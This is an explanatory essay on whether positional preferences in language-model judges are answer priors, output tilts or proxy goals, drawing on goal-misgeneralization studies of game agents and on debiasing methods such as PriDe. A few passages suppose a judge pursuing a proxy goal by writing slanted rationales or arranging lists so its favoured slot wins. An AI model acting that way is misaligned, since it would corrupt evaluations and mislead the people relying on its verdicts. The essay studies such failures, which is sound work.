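# Whether positional biases in language models are proxy goals or priors

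## Position preferences in language models and the question they raise

Position bias is a change in a language model's choice or accuracy caused by the order or position of the material rather than its content. In the simplest case, a model acting as a judge is asked which of two answers to a question is better, and it picks the one listed first. When asked again with the answers swapped, it still picks the first one, which is the answer it rejected before.

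Real language-model judges show position preferences, though the favoured slot varies. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) showed three models pairs of news summaries in both orders. For 908 pairs, the verdict of Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5 depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in one, while the other 113 fitted neither pattern. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second slot, but only 329 of its verdicts depended on the order. By contrast, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested judges in seven languages and found that they tended to favour the first slot. The preference can also vary within one model. In the data behind *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the older GPT-3.5 ran the same comparison of film summaries twice in a day and chose the first text 11% of the time in one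 run and 49% in the other.

This behaviour could have several different causes. The model may have learned to expect right answers in certain positions. Its output may simply be skewed toward one position, with no expectation or goal behind it. Or training may have given the model the goal of selecting whatever is in a certain position, which it pursues instead of the goal of picking the better answer.

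### Three effects under one name

Researchers use "position bias" for at least three effects. A model may prefer an answer's identifier, such as the letter A, wherever it appears in the list (label bias). It may prefer the option in a particular place, such as the top of the list, regardless of its label. And when the input is long, it may make better use of material near the start or the end than of material in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the term both for the effect of moving the right option from A to D and for the effect of moving the one useful document among twenty from the front of the prompt to the back.

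In an ordinary multiple-choice quiz, the letter A is always at the top, so moving the right answer from A to D changes both its label and its position, and a drop in accuracy could be due to either. Experimenters have to vary the two separately, and two results suggest that position is what matters. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) numbered the options in reverse, so that the small numbers were at the bottom of the list, and the models' predictions still clustered near the top. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a model that picks the best of several images chose the first position 52.5% of the time in lettered sets of four, where an even spread would give 25%, even though every image appeared once in each position. It still favoured the first position when two-character codes replaced the letters.

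Labels also have some effect of their own, though. *Maya a1* (2026) gave a decision model several options with identical descriptions and shuffled their names across the slots, so the options differed only in slot and name. Both influenced the model's choice. Changing the architecture to lay the options out in parallel removed the effect of the slot but not that of the name, which is good evidence that the two effects have different sources, at least in that model.

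Strictly speaking, only the preference for a place is a preference for a position, but label bias is similar enough to raise the same question: does the model expect A to be right, tilt towards A, or pursue A? The long-text effect looks more like uneven access to information, because a model that overlooks a sentence in the middle of a long document has not shown a preference for the ends. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) hid a few relevant sentences at the start, middle or end of a stretch of filler. They then asked one question that those sentences answered directly and another that required an inference from them. The models did worst when the sentences were in the middle, most clearly when the text filled no more than half of the context window (the longest input a model can take). But position had little effect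 on the inference question in cases where the model had answered the simpler question correctly.

### The swap test

The swap test is the usual way to detect a position preference. It presents the same options in different orders and checks whether the model's choice follows the content or the position. Suppose a model acting as a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. In 60 pairs it picks the same answer both times, so its choice follows the content. In 30 pairs it picks the first slot both times, and in 10 it picks the second slot both times.

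Position decided 40 of the 100 pairs, but the first slot's overall win rate makes the effect look mild. The first slot wins 60 times in the 60 content pairs, because each preferred answer appears first once and second once. It wins another 60 times in the 30 first-slot pairs, for a total of 120 wins out of 200, or 60%.

The gap between those two figures follows from a formula that Ok, Park and Lee (2026) derived for multiple-choice tests in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. When every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of a model's choices equals the share of questions whose answer changes with the order (the flip rate) times the unevenness of the choices on those questions alone (the skew). In the example, the flip rate is 0.40. The first slot takes 75% of the wins among the flipped pairs, which is 0.25 above an even split, and 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, the distance from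 50% to 60%. A judge that flipped on only 20 pairs, always towards the first slot, would also score 60%, since 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. A judge that flipped on 40 pairs, 20 in each direction, would score 50%, which looks unbiased even though position decided 40 pairs. A report that gives only the first slot's share of wins therefore leaves out how often position changed the answer.

Position bias can also mislead anyone trying to infer a model's preferences from its choices. The shopping agent in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) took the first-listed option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. If an agent always took the first option and the experimenter balanced the order, it would buy each of two products exactly half the time, and the totals would make it look as if it found them equally good.

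Testing in only one order is even worse. In the *PRIMEAPE* data, human annotators who had a preference favoured response A over response B in 58% to 64% of judgments on four of the five criteria. A judge tested only with A first could therefore pick the first response 60% of the time because it agrees with the annotators, without having any position bias.

Some of the count of 40 could be due to chance. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a judge that can barely tell two answers apart will sometimes change its verdict for reasons unrelated to order. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives an upper bound on how often this can happen. If a judge picks answer X with probability *p* regardless of order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. The panel of judges in that study disagreed with themselves on 55.4% of swapped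 pairs, and one of them, Gemma, did so on 78.8%. Simple noise of this kind cannot produce either rate, but a judge that ignored content and picked the first answer about 88% of the time would produce Gemma's.

A flip rate below one half does little by itself to separate position bias from noise, but the direction of the flips helps. Noise of this kind produces "first slot twice" and "second slot twice" equally often, so in the worked example it could account for 10 pairs each way. Position would then explain the surplus of 20 pairs in favour of the first slot.

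In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), small models changed 25–30% of their answers when the options were reordered. The paper attributes this to noise because the models gained about as many right answers as they lost. That inference seems weak, because if right answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model with a strong lean towards A would also gain about as many as it lost. It would be cleaner to ask each question twice in the same order, or to turn the randomness off as Zhang and colleagues did.

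For finer measurements, researchers use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, because independent influences on a choice add up on this scale. Let *c* be the pull of the content towards answer X and *b* the pull of the first slot. The log-odds of choosing X over its rival are then *c* + *b* when X is first and *c* − *b* when X is second. Half the sum of the two gives *c*, and half the difference gives *b*. Suppose a judge picks X 90% of the time when it is first and 50% when it is second. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, with natural logarithms of 2.2 and 0, so *c* and *b* are both 1.1. On content alone, this judge would pick X about 75% of the time, and the first slot multiplies the odds by three. Zhang and colleagues prove, for their version of this model, that *c* and *b* can't be separated using only one order, because only their sum is observed. A constant pull can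 also go unnoticed, because if the model always takes the likelier answer, *b* changes the choice only where it is larger than *c*. This is consistent with *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), which had models choose between investments. Moving an option could change the value a model attached to it, but the change affected the model's choices only where it was close to indifferent.

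### What the preference could be

Researchers trained a game-playing agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they later put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran to the end, getting past the obstacles as skillfully as before. They called the end of the level a proxy goal. They called the failure "goal misgeneralization", in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them towards an outcome other than the one its designers trained it for. A language model that picks the first slot regardless of its contents looks from the outside much like that agent.

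Whether the model is like that agent internally depends on distinctions that the everyday word "bias" blurs. An *answer prior* is an expectation about where the correct answer is, which the model holds before it weighs the options and which evidence can revise. For example, a student who has noticed that an examiner often puts the right answer at C might guess C when stuck. If the student then learns that this year's examiner avoids C, they will stop guessing it.

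A *response bias* is a fixed tendency to choose a particular position or label, whatever the task asks for. When asked which answer is *worse*, a judge with this bias still tends to choose the same position, whereas a judge with a prior that the better answer is there would tend to avoid it.

A *heuristic* is a rule that maps a cue to a response without representing an outcome to aim for. For example, a model might follow the rule "If the two answers look equally good, say A." Such a rule can be elaborate and apply only in special circumstances, but it still includes nothing about what saying A is meant to achieve.

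A *proxy goal* is an outcome that was correlated with reward in training and that the system pursues, by whatever actions lead to it, even when it no longer leads to reward. For a model acting as a judge, the outcome might be that the first-listed answer wins. A model with that goal would print the letter A when asked for a letter, and would also tend to use any other means it had of making the first answer win.

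People who doubt the goal reading often call a position preference a "mere prior", which can mean either an answer prior, something like a belief about where the right answer is, or a response bias, a fixed tilt in the output. The research literature has the same ambiguity. *Maya a1* counts any preference among identical options as "pure prior", and the "prior" over letters that Ok and colleagues estimate is the model's preference for each letter, whatever option it carries. Both measure a preference with the content removed or averaged out. They do not show that the model *expects* the right answer at A, because a fixed tilt would produce the same numbers. Evidence for one kind of "prior" therefore need not support the other.

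The answer matters in practice because companies and researchers use model judges to rank other models and to produce training data for them. If the preference is a prior, in either sense, an engineer can try to estimate it and remove it. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) sends a model many prompts with no meaningful content, records which positions it picks, and then places the right answers more often in the positions it seldom picks, so that lucky guesses stop inflating its score. The correction that Ok and colleagues tested estimates the letter prior on 5% of the questions and divides it out of the rest. Moving every right answer from one letter to another changed accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points on average before the correction, and by up to 9.6 after it.

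That is a gain, but the flip rate hardly changed. Answers that depended on the order still did, though they were spread more evenly across positions. Ok and colleagues do not settle whether the remaining flips come from errors in the estimate, from preferences that vary by question, or from something else. So even if the bias is a prior, subtraction has so far only partly corrected it.

On the goal reading, subtraction could miss the problem altogether. A system that pursues an outcome can put its other abilities to work for it, and the result need not look like a lean towards a letter. A judge might write reasons that favour the first answer and then follow its own reasons. An agent that gets to arrange a list might arrange it so that the favoured place wins. Reading the judge's explanations would be a poor safeguard, because Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges can write rationales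 that fit their verdicts even when the verdicts go against human preferences. (This is no evidence that the judges had a goal. It does mean that a tidy rationale is no evidence against one.)

Good test results also mean different things under the two readings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half, and found a gap of 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the preference is a tilt of the output, a figure like 0.004 is reassuring, provided the flip rate has also been checked. If it were a goal, the same figure would show only that the goal does not appear when the model chooses between two answers.

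## The game-playing agents that went to a place instead of the object

The idea that a trained system can end up pursuing a place comes largely from experiments with a few simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to play these games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. In CoinRun, described earlier, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The training software generated 100,000 different levels, so an agent could not get far by memorizing one sequence of jumps. But the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

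When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still went to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. In training, going right had earned exactly as much reward as going to the coin, so the agent could not have used the reward to distinguish between the two.

The agent did pick up some coins, because a coin can easily lie in the path of an agent that is heading right anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of agent again in *CoinRun* and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that chose at random between ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at staying alive. (They wrote the paper to present their own company's algorithm, which looks better if the ordinary agent does badly.) Langosco and colleagues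 instead compared their agent with one that couldn't see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

When the coin lay in a random place in just 2% of the 100,000 training levels, or about 2,000 of them, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more randomization helped further. Those were the only levels where an agent could run to the end without getting the coin, and they were enough for training to favour the coin. The network was evidently able to learn to go for coins, but in the original levels doing so never brought more reward than running to the end.

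Could the agent simply have *expected* the coin to be at the right-hand end? That would be the counterpart of an answer prior, and it would explain why the agent sets off to the right. It doesn't explain why the agent carries on when the coin is in view. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it. An agent that was after the coin, and was only wrong about where to find it, would have turned round. (One escape remains: perhaps the network could not recognize a coin that wasn't next to a wall. Its outward behaviour doesn't rule this out.)

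### A direction or a place?

In CoinRun, moving in a direction (right) and moving to a place (the end of the level) normally produce the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues found a way to distinguish them that depends on the agent's design. Its actor picks the moves, and its critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. Training uses those estimates to improve the actor.

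The researchers first checked what raised the critic's estimate, using images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If it had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back after overshooting. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. So the critic had learned to value that location, while the actor had learned to move right. The researchers call the actor's proxy a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

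This makes CoinRun a weaker example of an agent pursuing a place than it first appears. "Keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way" is a rule with no destination, so it is closer to a heuristic than to a proxy goal. The rule is hard to distinguish from pursuing the outcome of being as far right as possible, because the two lead to nearly the same moves in a game where progress nearly always means moving right. Looking inside a system can also mislead, since anyone who had examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

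The maze game is a better example, because no single direction leads through a maze. The agent is a mouse, and in training the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The route there differs from maze to maze and can lead down or left in places, so a mouse that followed a rule such as "go up and right" would get stuck.

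Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese placed randomly within a square region around the corner, using a different region size for each mouse. Mice trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese. It also seems odd compared with the coin experiment, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough. The difference is probably that heading towards the corner still brings a mouse to cheese placed anywhere near it, whereas a randomly placed coin is often well short of the end of the level.

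Agents can also learn to pursue things other than places. In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow line in a random spot. When the researchers then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. It seems the agent was attracted to anything that looked like a key, more than it had a clear idea of what keys are for.

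### The test with agents and devices

So far, we have used "goal" because the agent *looks* as if it is heading somewhere. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, which builds on earlier work by their co-author Laurent Orseau. It compares whether a path is better explained by an agent with some goal or by a "device", meaning a fixed policy that maps observations to actions and has no goal.

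Nobody knows in advance which goal or which device to consider, so the test averages over all of them:

*P*(path | agent) = Σ *P*(path | goal *R*) × *P*(*R*)

*P*(path | device) = Σ *P*(path | device *d*) × *P*(*d*)

Each sum is a mixture that weights every candidate by how plausible it was beforehand. On this definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the mixture of agents than under the mixture of devices.

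They tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were all the accessible squares, each equally plausible, plus the square that held the true goal. An agent took the best step towards its goal most of the time and a random step otherwise, and the calculation averaged over every possible rate of random steps. A device could observe only what kind of square was in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal), and all such devices were equally plausible. The table gives both probabilities for four sorts of path as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable path.

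| Path | Under the agents | Under the devices | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual square, and the path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, but the path leads to its old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized route, begun from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, and the path leads to its new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

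The second row corresponds to the mouse that goes to the empty corner. The gap between 14.1 and 30 makes the path about eight million times more probable under the agents than under the devices. The path counts as the work of an agent just as clearly as the path to the true goal does, even though it leads to the wrong square. The researchers wanted the definition to distinguish going to the wrong place competently from being lost.

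The low score of 0.0674 in the third row mostly reflects aimless wandering, so it doesn't show that the test could pick out a *skilful* device. A policy that has memorized one route doesn't specify what to do from a new starting point, so the researchers had it move at random for 50 steps unless it happened to cross the old route, which it then followed to the end. Fifty random moves among four directions have a negative log-probability of about 69, the same as the figure for the devices. Neither explanation predicts the path better than chance, and the agent explanation does slightly worse.

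The devices in this comparison were very weak. A device that observes only the square in front of it can't tell where it is on the grid, so it can't reliably return to one spot. If a device could read its own coordinates, a table with the right move for each of the 400 squares would take it to the old goal from anywhere, without representing a goal. The agent explanation would still have the advantage of being shorter, since it specifies one square instead of hundreds of table entries, but that advantage would be smaller.

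A script drew these paths to resemble the behaviour of the trained mice, so the test has sorted only clear-cut examples, not the networks themselves. Langosco and colleagues say that for larger environments it is hard to choose a sensible set of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible. The test also relies on evidence from many steps along a path, but a model that picks answer A takes only one step.

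### Inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of one of the mouse networks. It came from the series with the growing regions and had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. This network often goes out of its way for cheese, whereas Alex Turner, a co-author, reports that the network trained with cheese in one fixed square never does.

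In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line.

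That cuts the wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%, which still leaves more than one maze in six unexplained. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after the researchers had accounted for the number of steps, although a mouse planning a route would care only about steps, since it can't walk through walls. They take this to mean that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the pursuit of it. If so, the "goal" of getting cheese resembles a heuristic, because a cue on the screen switches it on.

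Mini and colleagues then looked for the network's internal record of the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, that change with the picture of the maze. The researchers picked out eleven channels by eye that had high values where the cheese was.

To check that these channels really carried the cheese's location, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels with values recorded in another. If the channels carry nothing but the cheese's location, a swap between two mazes with the cheese in the same spot should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, a swap from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases. A swap from a maze with the cheese in the same spot changed it in 11%. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, but they must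 carry something else as well. A second measure gave a less impressive contrast. Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, the swaps shifted the probabilities of the moves by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. The researchers admit that this is weaker than they would have expected if the channels tracked only the cheese. (An average over all squares may hide large shifts at a few important ones.)

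The researchers could also steer the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers. When they set one activation in one of the eleven channels to a high value, the mouse often went towards the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Steering was harder when the spot was far from the route to the top-right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the fake location, just as the ordinary mouse sometimes ignores cheese. On 13 by 13 mazes, the typical probability of each correct step towards the chosen spot was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with edits to all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the spot worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of registering cheese that the researchers had not found.

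All of this concerns the cheese, which the mouse was supposed to pursue. The proxy goal is the corner, and we can't tell from the eleven channels whether or how the network represents the corner.

Turner's separate work on a "top-right vector" deals more directly with the corner itself. He took a maze and made a second version with an extra passage that let the mouse reach the extreme top-right square. He ran the network on both and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Adding the difference back in as the mouse moved through a maze drew it more strongly to the corner. In some mazes where it had stopped at a dead end short of the corner, it now went the whole way. A vector from one maze also worked in some others. Mini and colleagues tested this on 100 mazes and found that adding the vector made the mouse more likely to take the path to the corner.

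Subtracting the vector, however, did almost nothing. If the vector captured whatever normally draws the mouse to the corner, subtracting it should have weakened the attraction. Turner says he doesn't know why it didn't. The network may have several overlapping mechanisms for going to the corner, so that removing one makes no difference. Or the vector may push the mouse towards the corner in a way that the unaltered network doesn't use. The vector also had no effect in one small maze, and a vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. So the top-right vector can strengthen the mouse's attraction to the corner, but it doesn't show where in the network that attraction comes from.

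### Belief or motive?

A more basic objection to calling the cheese channels part of a goal is that they may only hold the network's *belief* about where the cheese is. A hungry person who is told that their lunch has been moved to a different room will walk there instead, but their motive hasn't changed.

Some of the evidence in Mini and colleagues' own paper supports this reading. They made a "cheese vector" from the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, and in most of the mazes they examined, the mouse behaved just as it did when they removed the cheese from the maze. The vector worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. This is what one would expect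 if the vector means "there is cheese here", since the network has already registered the cheese.

The researchers reply that a motive in a network has to be made of simple operations, none of which will look like wanting anything on its own. They use "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target, where the target follows the cheese if there is any. Under this definition, changing where the network registers the cheese changes part of the motivation. They add that different channels seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions, so the channels do more than supply a shared map.

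The point about simple operations seems right, but it doesn't remove the distinction. In a thermostat, the thermometer and the setting are both simple pieces of metal or circuitry. Warming the thermometer turns the heating off, but the thermometer isn't the setting. Steering the mouse by editing the cheese channels is like warming the thermometer. It shows that something later in the network turns a cheese location into movement, and this is the better candidate for a motive. Mini and colleagues have not isolated it. To isolate it, one would want an edit that made the mouse head for another object while it still registered the cheese correctly.

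The same distinction applies to answer priors and proxy goals in language models. An edit that made a model choose A more often could have changed either which answer it registers as correct or what it is trying to do.

### Preferences that fit one ranking

If an agent has learned to value certain things, its choices between them should be consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 298 agents. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them again on a different object. Next, they put the agents in mazes with two objects, most of which the agents had never been trained to reach, and recorded which one each agent reached first. They tested every agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

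For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and assumed that the difference between two scores sets the log-odds of choosing one over the other. This assumption is demanding, because an agent that favours a cross over a ring by 3 to 1, and a ring over a diamond by 2 to 1, must then favour the cross over the diamond by 6 to 1. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the favourite in the rest. Leaving out pairs that were close to a tie, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

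The training did not require consistent preferences. Each agent had earned its reward by going to one object at a time, so its choices between two unfamiliar objects could have been inconsistent. Values from the first round of training still influenced the agents' preferences after the second. Brown and Young built a model to predict these preferences from the training alone, and it picked the right favourite in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs when it used both rounds and in 77.3% when it used only the last.

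But these preferences were for colours and shapes. The training software put the goal in a random square each time, so its place never predicted reward and training gave the agents no reason to prefer one. The agents also shared one design and one type of maze, and Brown and Young trained each of them only once. Which type of feature matters most may also vary with the set-up. Shape usually counted for more than colour here, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent went by colour when it chose the yellow gem over the line.

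A consistent ranking is also weaker evidence for a goal than it seems, because one score per slot would also perfectly fit the choices of a model with a fixed tilt towards the first slot. Talk of goals is more natural for Brown and Young's agents because they had to find their way through a different layout of walls each time to reach the object they favoured.

### Why researchers spoke of a goal

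Langosco and colleagues use the word "goal" for a pattern of behaviour. In their sense, an agent has a goal if it acts capably and appears to be optimizing some reward, whether or not its designers chose that reward. This definition doesn't require the network to search internally through possible actions for the one that best serves an objective, and they say explicitly that they have not shown that it does so.

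The mouse fits that description because where it ends up stays fairly constant when the maze changes, even though its moves differ. A turn that leads to the corner in one maze leads to a dead end in the next, and the mouse mostly takes the correct turn in both. The match isn't perfect, since the network that Mini and colleagues studied often goes to the cheese and in some mazes stops short of the corner. Still, "it is going to the top right" predicts its behaviour across thousands of mazes far more simply than any list of turns.

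When the cheese moves, the mouse still solves the maze about as competently as it did in training, but it uses that skill to reach an empty corner. An agent that had merely broken down in the new setting would wander or get stuck, as the agent following a memorized route did on the grid.

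## The case that position preferences are priors

On this view, a language model's answer combines its judgment of the options' content with a standing preference for certain letters or places. The preference decides the answer when the judgment is weak and makes little difference when it is strong. This doesn't require the model to represent the first place as something to reach. A mouse that reaches the same corner in many different mazes has to make a long series of correct turns, and a goal explains them all at once. A model that answers "A" makes only one move, so a standing preference may be enough to explain it.

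Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave this view its standard form in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The models are now old, but researchers still use the method as a baseline. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU, an exam-style test with 57 subjects. Its score rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every right answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every right answer to D. GPT-3.5 favoured C instead, scoring 74.2% with the right answers there and 60.9% with them at D.

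### A preference multiplied by a judgment

Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two factors:

*P*(letter) ∝ *P*prior(letter) × *P*content(the option shown under that letter)

The sign ∝ means the products are scaled to add up to 1. The first factor is the same for a given letter whichever option it labels, while the second, which the researchers call the model's "true belief" about an option, doesn't change when that option moves in the list.

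Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y. On content alone it favours Y by 2 to 1, and its prior favours the letter A over B by 3 to 1. When X is labelled A, the content gives A odds of 1 to 2. The prior triples these to 3 to 2, so the judge picks X. When the labels are swapped, the content gives A odds of 2 to 1. The prior triples these to 6 to 1, so the judge picks Y. Its choice changes with the labels, although it rates Y's content higher both times.

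The model's odds in the two orders are enough to recover both factors. The log-odds of A are ln 3 − ln 2 in the first order and ln 3 + ln 2 in the second. Half their sum is ln 3, the prior, and half their difference is ln 2, the content. The earlier swap-test formula used the log-odds of an answer instead of a letter, so its sum gave the content and its difference the position. Dividing A's odds by three removes the prior and leaves 1 to 2 in the first order and 2 to 1 in the second, so Y is now favored in both.

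### Estimating the prior and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation"), extends this calculation to more than two options. It presents a question to the model once for each rotation of the options, so if there are four, each appears once under every letter. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the four versions, which requires no answer key. Because every letter has been paired with the same four options, content adds the same amount to each average. If the formula holds, any remaining difference between the letters comes from the prior.

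Asking every question four times would take a lot of computation, so PriDe does this for only a small share of the questions, such as 5%. It averages the priors from those questions and divides the letter probabilities on all the others by that average. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) adapts the method to questions with several right answers, and illustrates the original version with a model whose average prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the other three letters. On a new question, the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing by the priors gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the answer changes from A to B.

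The best evidence that position preferences are priors is that an estimate of the preference from one set of questions can reduce the bias on others. Zheng and colleagues got similar priors whether they used 2% or 20% of a test. They also estimated priors in one domain and applied them in another, using four groups of MMLU subjects and the ARC science questions. Averaged over all 20 models, those priors reduced the bias in the new domain. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the domains were far apart, such as when they applied a prior from the humanities to ARC. If the preference came from the options' content, we wouldn't expect an estimate from history questions to help with engineering questions.

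The answers that PriDe changed also fit the view that position preferences are priors. The model usually had low confidence in its original answer, and the new answer was typically its original second choice. We would expect this if a modest preference had been deciding the answer when two options were close.

### Letters or places?

In an ordinary multiple-choice quiz, the prior for A includes any preference for the first option, so PriDe removes the letter and position preferences together. To find out which preference mattered more, Zheng and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they shuffled the letters so that B or D might come first. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the options themselves.

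"Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors" measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across questions with the right answer at A, at B and so on. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 percentage points with the usual lettering, 5.1 with the letters shuffled to break the link between letter and position, and 1.0 with no letters. Because removing the letters reduced the bias far more than shuffling them did, the paper concluded that label bias, which it calls "token bias", was the main cause.

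However, removing the letters also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option in full, and the researchers compared the probability of each option's text for the other models. This change could account for some of the improvement. Without letters, LLaMA-13B had hardly any bias left, but LLaMA-30B still had a lot, and Llama-2-70B became slightly more biased on two of the three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that preferences for labels and positions may partly cancel each other out in some models.

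In the newer experiments with reversed numbers and coded image labels, described earlier, the preference mostly followed an option's position rather than its label. So label bias probably outweighs position bias in some models and tasks but not in others. This variation doesn't matter much for the prior view, because a prior can have one factor for the label and another for the position.

### How the method has held up

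PriDe corrects the probabilities of the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. But a chat model may begin with "Sure!" and give its answer later. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared the most probable letter at the start with the answer the model went on to write. The two differed 56.8% of the time in Gemma-7B and 51.4% in Llama-2-7B. For both models, the written answers were less biased than the first-token answers, even after PriDe's correction. In Mistral-7B, where the mismatch was only 10.2%, PriDe did reduce the bias.

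Much of the preference in Gemma's first-token probabilities did not carry over to the answers it wrote, which were also much more accurate (50.8% against 30.2% on MMLU). Some of the bias therefore came from how researchers read off the answer, which weakens the case for treating every measured prior as an expectation about right answers.

Later results are mixed as well. Ok and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guda and others in which PriDe on average improved the bias measure Zheng and colleagues had used but worsened other measures. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) still uses PriDe as a comparison method, along with CalibraEval, which learns a more general mapping from observed to unbiased probabilities instead of dividing by one fixed set of numbers.

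Ok and colleagues' own test is the most thorough, with 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks. As one check, they divided by the correct prior with its values assigned to the wrong letters. If PriDe worked only by disturbing the answers, this should have helped about as much as the correct prior. The scrambled prior increased the skew of the answers that changed with the order of the options by about a third, while the correct prior reduced it by a little more than a third. These answers also leaned towards the letters that the estimated prior favoured. So PriDe finds a preference that is specific to each model.

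One of their examples resembles the judge with the 3-to-1 prior. They asked the small model Phi-3-mini which type of energy a radiator gives off, and it answered A in all four rotations. When "heat" was under B, C or D, the model still gave it 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the rest went to whatever was at A. The content affected the model's probabilities, but the preference for A was strong enough to outweigh it each time.

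### Does one prior fit every question?

Zheng and colleagues' formula allows each question to have its own prior. Only PriDe's shortcut, which averages a few priors and applies the result to the remaining questions, depends on one prior being good enough for all.

PriDe's correction can fail if the prior differs between questions. If a judge favours Y over X by 2 to 1 on two questions, its prior might give A 90% on the first and 50% on the second. The average is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, so PriDe divides A's odds by 7/3 on both questions. On the first question, A's odds fall from 18 to about 7.7 when Y is in position A, and from 4.5 to about 1.9 when X is. A still wins both times, so the judge's choice still changes when the answers swap places. On the second question, the judge chose Y in both orders before the correction. After it, A's odds are about 0.86 when Y is in position A and 0.2 when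 X is, so B wins both times and the judge's choice now depends on the order.

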